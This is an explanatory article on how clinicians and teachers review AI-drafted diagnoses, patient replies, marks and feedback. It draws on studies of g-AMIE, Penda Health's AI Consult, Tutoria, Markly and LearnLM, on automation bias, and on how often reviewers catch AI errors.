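# Human feedback as a check on AI in education and healthcare

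## What does it mean for a person to check an AI's output in a clinic or a school?

Human review of AI output means that a qualified person examines what an AI system has produced before it affects anyone. Hospitals, medical practices, schools and exam boards rely on it as their usual safeguard, because AI systems now draft diagnoses, replies to patients, exam marks and comments on students' work, and some of those drafts are wrong. The clinician or teacher can accept a draft, edit it, reject it or report it to whoever runs the system. Both professions assume that an expert will notice when an AI's answer is wrong.

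A patient might write to her doctor through a clinic's online portal to ask about a blood test. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, receives her message with a summary of her health record and drafts a reply. The doctor deletes what is wrong or unnecessary, adds what is missing, and sends it. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared such drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves, and they describe two ways this process can fail. The doctor may lose the time the draft should have saved because it needs heavy editing, or may send a poor draft unedited, so that the patient receives its errors. Editing seems to be normal, since *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to change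 the drafts before sending them.

Teachers in England mark some coursework that counts towards national qualifications. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large UK exam boards, lets schools decide whether their teachers may use AI tools to help with this marking. But JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) does not allow AI to be the sole marker. A human assessor must read all of the work, decide what mark it deserves regardless of the AI tool's output, and take responsibility for the result.

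The doctor and the teacher check AI output in different ways. The doctor starts from the AI's draft, and whatever she doesn't change stays in the reply. The teacher, if he follows the rule, marks the work in full himself before giving the AI's mark any weight. The school's check is stricter in principle, but it saves much less time, so the teacher has more reason to cut it short.

### Review, oversight and the pull of the machine's answer

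A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect a person's health, education or legal position and is hard to undo. Diagnoses and exam grades are high-stakes, but comments on a practice essay are not. Replies to patient messages can be either, since one might confirm an appointment and another might advise someone to stop a medicine.

Human review, in the sense used from here on, is the examination of an output by a clinician or teacher who then accepts, edits, rejects or reports it. Human oversight is wider. It covers the legal and organisational arrangement that lets people understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to give named people the role and train them for it. Their example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT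 scans. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report on one patient is doing human review. Around her, a senior radiologist audits past decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance, and a committee can restrict its use to certain groups of patients. All of them together make up the oversight. (The law has its own definitions, which the sections on education and healthcare law take up.)

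Overseers also need the power to change the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, gives an example from English schools in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not alter how the algorithm was applied. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists what an overseer needs: access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

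A reviewer can have full formal authority over an AI's output and still not use it. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) draws on legal research to argue that the AI remains the real decision-maker whenever a person approves its output without checking it, for instance because an employer has told them to.

Even without any such instruction, people tend to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. This tendency is called automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it was already well documented in settings such as aviation before modern AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake it leads to. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it.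 In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt them to.

In the portal example, omissions are harder for the doctor to catch than false sentences, which are at least on the screen for her to strike out. Seegmiller and colleagues found that language models were especially weak at asking patients for further information, such as whether the pain is only in the lower back. The doctor will add a missing question like this only if she has thought about the patient independently of the draft.

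Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or answer, from a person or a machine, to pull a later judgement towards it. It overlaps with automation bias but does not require trust in the machine. A teacher who would have given an essay 11 out of 20 may give it 13 after seeing the AI's 15, even if he has a low opinion of the software. Telling him that the AI is unreliable may therefore do little good. Whether he reads the essay before or after seeing the AI's result matters a good deal for anchoring, but JCQ's rule that the assessor must determine the mark regardless of that result does not specify the order.

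### Is the output right, and is it acceptable?

Schools and hospitals expect reviewers to check both that an AI's output is accurate and that it is ethical, meaning fair, lawful, suited to the person it concerns and open to challenge. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) likewise distinguishes the risk of inaccurate outputs from the risk of unfair ones.

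Accuracy is the simpler idea, but it means something slightly different in each sector. A patient either has a bleed in the brain or does not, and later scans usually show which. No comparable fact determines an essay's mark, which is right if it applies the mark scheme as trained examiners would. Examiners disagree, especially on open-ended tasks. Williamson adds that even close agreement with human marks is not enough to show that an AI's marks are valid without evidence that they reflect what the exam is supposed to measure. For example, a system that had learned to reward length could agree with examiners for years, until students found out and started writing longer essays.

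An accurate output can still fail the other test. A treatment plan may be correct for the disease but useless to a patient who cannot travel to the hospital three times a week. A draft reply may be medically sound but disclose private information to a family member who shares the account. A grade may be deserved even though nobody can explain it, which is a serious defect when students can appeal. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told members of parliament that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

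Fairness is the hardest of these for a single reviewer to check, even a careful one. Suppose an AI marker gives students who write English as a second language one mark too few, on average. Each mark, taken alone, looks low but defensible, and a teacher with thirty essays can correct one without learning that it was part of a pattern. The pattern shows only when many marks are compared, which is why Gaube and colleagues assign group fairness to people who monitor many decisions over days or weeks.

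Another danger is that a reviewer may appear to provide both accuracy and ethical control while providing neither. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes an imaginary hospital where doctors approve treatment plans from a system called DocBot. It argues that a doctor's signature does not make the diagnoses more accurate, and that the doctor may be no more able than the patient to explain them. Patients may well still trust the diagnoses more because a doctor has signed them.

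### Correcting one case and changing the system

When the radiologist corrects a report, she helps one patient, but the AI tool is unchanged and may make the same mistake on a similar scan. To change the tool, someone has to record her correction, collect it with others, recognise a common fault, and then retrain the model, redesign the software, or stop using it for the patients it serves badly. Gaube and colleagues call correcting individual outputs real-time oversight, and call this wider process systemic oversight. A radiologist takes part in both when she overrides a false alarm and also reports that the tool keeps raising false alarms of that kind. But reporting is extra work, and it achieves nothing unless someone who receives the report has the time and authority to respond.

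In AI research, "human feedback" usually refers instead to people rating outputs while a model is still in training. Developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model so that answers like the preferred one become more likely. The raters aren't deciding anything about a particular patient or student, but their ratings affect every output the model later produces.

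Using human feedback to train a model can be very different from having a doctor review a draft, as research on patient messages shows. Seegmiller and colleagues trained models on 144,000 past exchanges between patients and clinicians. They also trained some on pairs of better and worse replies. Software agents wrote the better replies, guided by eight themes, such as empathy and questions about medication, that the researchers had developed with 13 doctors and nurses. Clinical judgement therefore reached the models through past messages and the list of themes, and the training did not require a clinician to approve replies to current patients. Someone still needs to check what a model trained this way writes.

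### The arithmetic of a check

How much a check on accuracy achieves depends on three rates. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let d be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. Reviewers also make false corrections, changes that turn a right output into a wrong one; let f be the share of right outputs that suffer this. Out of N outputs, the reviewer misses N·e(1 − d) errors and introduces N·(1 − e)f new ones, so the number of errors left after review is:

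N[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f]

Suppose an AI produces N outputs and a fraction e of them are wrong, so that without review there would be N·e errors. A reviewer corrects a fraction d of the wrong outputs and introduces errors into a fraction f of the right ones. Review reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f, which means the reviewer must correct more outputs than the reviewer makes wrong.

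The table shows this calculation for 1,000 outputs and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and makes 2% of correct answers wrong. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from a study. The 60% catch rate may be too high, since in a simulation summarised in Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with errors in AI drafts.

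| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 70 | 28 | 18.6 | about 47 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 19.6 | about 28 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 19.8 | about 24 |

With the weaker AI, the reviewer removes a third of the errors. With the better one, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, leaves more errors than he found. At these rates, he breaks even when the AI's error rate is about 3.2%. If the AI's error rate were 2%, he would have to catch more than 98% of the errors to reduce the total, or wrongly change less than about 1.2% of the correct outputs. At 1%, he would add errors even if he caught every one of the AI's, because in every 1,000 outputs he would repair 10 and spoil nearly 20.

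So a more accurate AI makes useful review harder. This follows from the numbers even if reviewers stay careful, and in practice they will probably grow careless. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Williamson warns that people may check work less well than they would have done it themselves, particularly when most of what they check is right.

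Reviewers also cannot solve the problem just by being more suspicious. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong and stops when the evidence seems strong enough to act on. A reviewer who acts on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also overturn more right answers, so d and f tend to rise together. To catch more errors without overturning more right answers, a reviewer needs better evidence or more skill in reading it. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people intervene too readily in good output because they want to contribute, underestimate the system's accuracy, and trust human judgement over a machine's.

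The DocBot example shows how demanding checking is. In-Mind supposes that DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and that doctors manage 80%. If a doctor always replaced DocBot's answer with her own, and her mistakes were unrelated to the machine's, then in 1,000 cases she would correct 80 of its 100 errors but spoil 180 of its 900 right answers. That would leave 200 errors, the same number she would make alone. To improve on DocBot, she has to know when to prefer her own view, which is a different skill from diagnosis.

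The formula counts every error as equally bad, which is plainly false in medicine. In the 2% row, the reviewer fixes 12 errors and introduces about 20, so his work is still worthwhile if the errors he fixes are, on average, more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the ones he adds. A doctor who catches a missed cancer but also orders a few unnecessary scans may easily meet that threshold. It is harder to see why errors in exam marking would differ this much in harm, since wrongly lowering a student's mark hurts her about as much as wrongly raising it helps her.

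## How do clinicians and teachers review and correct AI output?

The number of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on what appears on the screen, which parts the reviewer can change, and what happens after the reviewer clicks "approve". Usually an AI writes a draft and a person decides whether to release it. At a group of clinics in Kenya, the clinician instead makes the decision and an AI comments on it.

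### A physician releases the AI's advice

Google's g-AMIE (guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an experimental system that interviews patients by text chat and then hands the case to a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's central rule, which lets it ask about symptoms and medical history but forbids it to tell the patient a diagnosis or recommend a treatment for their particular case. Only a physician can release that advice.

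The interview begins with general questions about the complaint and the patient's history. Once g-AMIE has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks narrower questions to decide between them. It then summarises what the patient said, invites corrections, and explains that a physician will see the conversation. A separate AI agent checks every reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply if it finds any.

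After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note in SOAP format: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (what to do next). It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and the next steps. The physician then opens an interface that Google calls the clinician cockpit, which shows the interview transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right.

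The physician can edit any part of the note or the message, but not the transcript, which is her evidence of what the patient said. In one case, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The note would have looked consistent on its own, so a physician would have needed the transcript to find the mistake. When she has finished, she either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She can't just send the patient a quick question, which physicians who used the cockpit complained about in interviews.

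Vedadi and colleagues tested the procedure with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice, and they wrote their own notes and draft messages. Twenty physicians with more experience (a median of 12 years in practice) then reviewed the cases in the cockpit. They didn't know who had done each interview, and they were told to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. A separate panel of 19 physicians then rated the results.

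| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer saw no clinically significant reason to edit the message | 55% | 58.3% | 45% |
| Diagnoses no better after review | 93.3% | 80% | 83.3% |
| Panel approved of the reviewer's decision | 50% | 40% | 28.3% |

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier Google study spent on a full text consultation. This compares two separate experiments, so the saving is only a rough estimate, and it doesn't measure effort. In interviews, physicians described reading and editing the notes as hard work, and g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than those of the human interviewers.

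Across all three groups, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they read, most often the plan. They added tests or told the patient to seek more urgent care. They also removed details the patient had never mentioned, which appeared about as often in the human interviewers' notes as in g-AMIE's. With g-AMIE, they also spent time cutting text such as its long justifications for each diagnosis.

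Whether the editing helped is much less clear. The panel thought review had improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Some of those 13 may be false corrections, but the panel could also have been mistaken. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and the panel had different readers in mind. Deleting the reasoning behind a diagnosis makes the note quicker for a colleague to use, but a panel that wanted to see the reasoning may rate the note lower.

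Review improved the diagnoses more often where the drafts were worse, which fits the arithmetic in the previous section. An automated grader found that g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios. Among the human interviewers, the figure was 53.3% for early-career physicians and 63.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The human interviewers were doing an unfamiliar task without training, and physicians in particular are used to telling patients what they think, so these results shouldn't be taken as a general ranking of AI and clinicians.

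Physicians also open a case in the cockpit only after the patient has finished talking with g-AMIE, so any advice that slipped through would reach the patient before a physician could review it. Raters judged that g-AMIE kept to the rule against advice in 90% of scenarios, and they found no definite breach in the rest. Alan, a telehealth company, supervises its chatbot Mo more closely. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. This requires a doctor to be available throughout, which g-AMIE's designers were trying to avoid.

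### The AI comments on the clinician's decision

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship rather than a full medical degree. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one clinical officer, Njeri, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited AI Consult, a tool that double-checks her work. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

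*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs in the background of the electronic patient record. Whenever the clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to the next, the tool sends the record so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in less than three seconds.

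Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her original decision. If she changes it, the software checks the record again and may return a different colour.

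Small details of this design mattered. Penda had considered running the check when the patient left the room for the pharmacy or the laboratory. But by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and felt awkward taking it back. An earlier version gave advice only when asked, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also had to relax its standards for red alerts about incomplete medical histories, because clinicians begin to ignore alerts that appear too often.

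The software keeps a copy of what the clinician entered, each alert, and the final record. Managers use this to calculate a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check on some part of the record was still red. A high rate can mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or read them and disagreed. Clinicians can also rate each response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated about one in eight, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive.

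In early 2025 Penda gave the AI Consult tool to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits and had physicians rate a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also spent longer on each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

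These figures warrant caution, partly because OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians rated the visits from written records, without seeing the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

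Installing the tool did not produce these results on its own. During the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left about 35–40% of visits in red, only slightly fewer than clinicians for whom the software ran silently. Penda then coached clinicians individually, appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, and showed everyone how their rate compared with their peers'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

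An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during that first month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably or record acknowledgements.

Visits that ended with a green check still contained errors fairly often, according to the physicians who rated them. They found a diagnostic error in about 20% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in about a third of visits where the last check of the treatment was green. The rates for visits left in red were much higher (46% and 68%), so the colours were informative, but green did not prove that the clinician was right.

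*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. The trial included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. The failure rate was 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without it, which was not a significant difference after adjustment for variation between clinicians and clinics.

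Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits from the same trial judged that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. The two results can both be true because about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

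Agweyu and colleagues also looked at how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. Kenyan family physicians judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of the alerts, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The family physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%.

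So these clinicians usually received sound warnings but, in the experts' opinion, usually responded to them badly. Automation bias would lead to the opposite mistake of following the AI too readily. One likely reason for the poor responses is that Penda added incentives to use the tool in the earlier study but not in this trial. Another is that following an alert takes work. The clinician may have to question the patient again, repeat a measurement or abandon a plan, whereas approving an AI's draft is a reviewer's easiest option.

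One advantage of AI Consult is that the clinician has to commit to a diagnosis before the AI comments on it, so the AI's answer can't anchor her first judgement. Its earlier comments on the patient's history may still influence her indirectly. The drawback of this order is that the patient benefits only if the clinician is willing to change her mind.

### Teachers edit feedback before students see it

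School feedback systems are closer to g-AMIE. The AI writes feedback for the student, and a teacher decides what the student receives. Most of this feedback is formative, meaning it is intended to help students improve rather than to grade them.

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a platform called Tutoria, conducted mostly with Brazilian teachers of chemistry and computer science. A teacher reads a student's short written answer and tags all or part of it as correct, partly correct or incorrect. A language model then drafts a comment based on the question, the answer and the tag. The teacher can send the draft as it is, edit it or write a new comment. The platform stores both the draft and the final version, so the researchers could compare them.

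This procedure leaves the most important judgement to the teacher, who has to read the student's answer and decide whether it is right before the AI drafts anything. The AI then explains that decision to the student. The explanation can still contain errors, but a teacher who tags carefully has already done much of the work needed to notice them.

In data covering 117 teachers and 1,349 drafts, teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. Fifty-seven teachers never edited a draft, while the tenth who edited most often changed about two-thirds or more of theirs. Teachers reviewed an average of 11.5 drafts each, but a few reviewed very many, so the 77.8% figure depends heavily on those few. A teacher who reviewed three drafts and changed none may have received three good ones.

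When teachers did edit the drafts, they mostly shortened them. The edited drafts went from an average of 48 words to 41, usually with much the same meaning. The share containing explanations or advice on how to improve, rather than only saying what was right or wrong, fell from about 60% to 48%. It's hard to say whether students gained from this, because shorter comments are easier to read but the deleted text may have explained the mistake.

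A few edits showed real disagreement with the AI. One teacher replaced the AI's congratulations on a correct answer with a comment that the answer was generic and incomplete. Another kept the AI's judgment that the answer was correct but added a warning about plagiarism. Some teachers rewrote English drafts in Portuguese. Edits like these draw on knowledge of the class or the student that wasn't in the model's instructions.

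Borchers and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the text of a draft alone, whether a teacher would edit it. Given one draft that a teacher had edited and one that no teacher had, the best model would rank the edited one higher about 75% of the time. That is well short of reliable, but a better version might help direct teachers to the drafts that most need their attention.

Singapore's education ministry has developed Markly, an AI tool for marking longer written work. Geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can already use it, and some schools are piloting it for English, history and social studies. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes how Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher, first marked three to five student scripts in detail and gave them to the tool so that it could learn his style. Markly then comments on content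 and flags errors in spelling, grammar and sentence structure. Teachers review, edit or reject its suggestions before students see them, and the ministry holds teachers responsible for whatever they share.

Ghazali's students were on their sixth draft of a social media post two weeks after finishing the first. He estimated that marking six rounds himself would take almost a whole term, compared with three weeks using Markly. He still has six rounds of comments to check, so much of that saving must come from spending less time on each script. This could be a problem if quick checks miss too much, but Tushara's article gives no figures on that.

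Markly can also suggest grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off because he wants students to concentrate on improving their work. He grades the final version without AI. One of his students, Chloe Loh, said that the AI sometimes used complicated terms and that Ghazali explained her weak spots in a way she could understand. Some of the correction therefore happens in conversation after students receive the feedback, and an editing log would not record it.

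### Tutors approve an AI's messages during a live chat

A teacher has less time to think when reviewing a live conversation than when reviewing written work, because the student is waiting. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested live review with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Eedi runs an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model adapted for teaching.

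When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. Some chats were with a human tutor alone. In the others, LearnLM drafted each message, and one of 17 expert tutors approved, edited or replaced it before the platform sent it. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. It had no record of earlier sessions, so its drafts could not acknowledge returning students.

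Tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts without any change, or 76.4% counting those in which they altered only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The most common reason for an edit was pace (44.3% of edits). LearnLM tended to keep asking students to explain their reasoning after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, for example to make a message sound less artificial or more personal.

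Tutors rarely had to correct the mathematics. After the trial, they reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The LearnLM Team reports this as an error rate of 0.1% of all drafts. But the review covered only the quarter of messages that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any mistakes in messages they had approved unchanged. The real rate could therefore be higher, though large numbers of unnoticed errors seem unlikely because the subject was school mathematics, LearnLM had the correct explanation to work from, and expert tutors were checking its drafts.

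Students did at least as well with supervised LearnLM as with a human tutor alone. Of the students who used supervised LearnLM, 66.2% answered the first question of the next unit correctly, compared with 60.7% of those who had chatted with a human tutor. The plausible difference ranges from 1.4 points in favour of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favour of LearnLM. The trial didn't test LearnLM without supervision, so it can't show how much the tutors' review contributed to these results.

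Most of the tutors (82.4%) said the most useful thing about LearnLM was being able to support several students at once. This is also the economic case for such tools, but it divides the reviewer's attention. A tutor with one chat can check every draft against the whole conversation, but with several she has to remember where each student is, under time pressure, while most of the drafts she reviews are fine.

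In *Launched*, Eedi calls the results of this small trial "signposts, not conclusions". It began a second trial with Google DeepMind in April 2026. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, the plan is to recruit 1,200 students and measure their progress with an independent standardised test.

A high approval rate in these studies could mean that the drafts were good, but it could also mean that the reviewers had stopped looking closely. Borchers and colleagues make the same point about Tutoria, where teachers may have accepted drafts because they were short of time. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to know which drafts were wrong.

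### Who authorises each action?

These procedures differ most in what can happen without a person's approval. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (November 2026), Liu and Liu proposed a scale for this, the clinical autonomy gradient, with five levels from A0 to A4. They designed it for healthcare, but the educational tools fit on it too. The placements in the table are based on how each system works and are not Liu and Liu's own.

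| Level | What the AI does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Supplies information | None of the systems above |
| A1: advisory decision support | Gives advice, while a person decides and acts | AI Consult |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must authorise in each case | g-AMIE's message to the patient; Tutoria; Markly; LearnLM with a tutor |
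| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without approval for each case | g-AMIE's interview with the patient |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes | None of the systems above |

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the AI prepares things, such as orders or messages, that a person only has to release. AI-drafted replies to patients' messages reach this level, but AI Consult does not, because the clinician has to make any change herself. At A3, the AI acts without a person approving that particular case at that time.

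Liu and Liu classify each task along with how an organisation uses the tool for it, so one product can appear at more than one level. For example, g-AMIE needs a physician's approval to send a diagnosis but not to ask a patient about chest pain. The same marking software could be at A1 in one school and A3 in another. British exam boards require teachers to decide marks themselves, so the AI's mark is only advice. If an exam board let software award most marks and sent only the doubtful essays to an examiner, the marking of the other essays would be at A3.

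For A2, Liu and Liu require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Software can easily make it explicit and specific by asking for a click on every message, but it can't ensure that the person who clicks is informed. A physician who compares g-AMIE's note with the transcript meets that condition, and one who reads only the draft message probably doesn't, yet the cockpit would send the message for both. If reviewers routinely approve drafts without reading them, a system classified as A2 is operating at A3, and the patients or students who rely on the check have no way of knowing.

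## How often do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

A high approval rate could mean that the AI's drafts are good or that reviewers are careless. Some researchers therefore give clinicians AI output with known errors, often ones the researchers planted, and count how many the clinicians catch. Catch rates range from about 16% to 82% across these studies and one trial that counted an AI's own errors in a working hospital. Much of that variation seems to come from differences in the kind of error.

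### Faulty replies and false facts

The simulation of patient messages mentioned in the first section comes from *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, by Biro and colleagues (2025). They asked 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington to check and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes all four. One draft misspelt a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

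On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician addressed all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, between four and eight physicians per draft must have edited it without correcting the error, and an editing log would record them as active reviewers.

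Only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis. The draft offered general advice about stomach viruses, which might be good advice for another child, so a physician had to diagnose the case herself to see what was missing. Omissions don't fully explain the missed errors, though, because at least 13 physicians also missed the misspelt medicine, which was on the screen.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less attentive because most of the drafts were fine. If so, 14 good drafts out of 18 were enough to make them less attentive, and doctors using a more accurate AI might be even less so. However, the study was small, with 20 physicians and four errors giving only 80 chances to catch one, and the physicians weren't replying to real patients.

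Junior clinicians did worse in a study that npj Digital Medicine published in September 2026. They had to identify hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, in medical information written by GPT-4o. Ashoo (2026) reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and that 13% of the clinicians found none. They were no better at finding hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher.

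A reviewer who catches 15.8% of an AI's mistakes can still add more errors than she removes. If the AI were wrong 7% of the time, this would happen once she wrongly changed more than about 1.2% of its correct outputs.

Ashoo, a physician, divides checking an AI's medical answer into three steps. The reviewing physician first confirms that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them. She then judges whether the AI has interpreted them properly, for instance by checking whether a trial excluded patients like hers. Finally, she decides whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence together and suits her patient. The first step takes a few clicks, but the last can take as long as answering the question without AI, so a busy reviewer has good reason to stop early. If she does, an answer with genuine citations and a wrong conclusion will get through.

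Ashoo cautions that the hallucination study used simulated encounters and that its results may not apply to experienced doctors. Experience probably helps, but the physicians in Biro's simulation were in independent practice and still missed most of the errors.

### Wrong diagnoses

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from a trial in Pakistan in which researchers planted an error in the AI's suggestion. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that gets worse as the day goes on. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggests amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cites an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical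 activity, as support. Bihorac points out that the physicians had never received an electromyogram.

Comparing the AI's reasoning with the case notes would have exposed the problem, because the notes included the antibody result but no electromyogram. A physician didn't need rare knowledge to notice this.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They were free to use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and could also consult the usual reference works. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors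 into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with sound recommendations and 73.3% in the group with some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound recommendations and 76.1% in the other group.

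These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations the second group received were sound. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they must have chosen the right diagnosis about 62% of the time on the three flawed ones, a drop of nearly 30 points. This rough estimate suggests that most physicians still reached the right diagnosis when the AI offered a wrong one.

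Physicians can also reach the right diagnosis without catching the AI's error. Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some may have avoided its mistakes because they never saw its advice.

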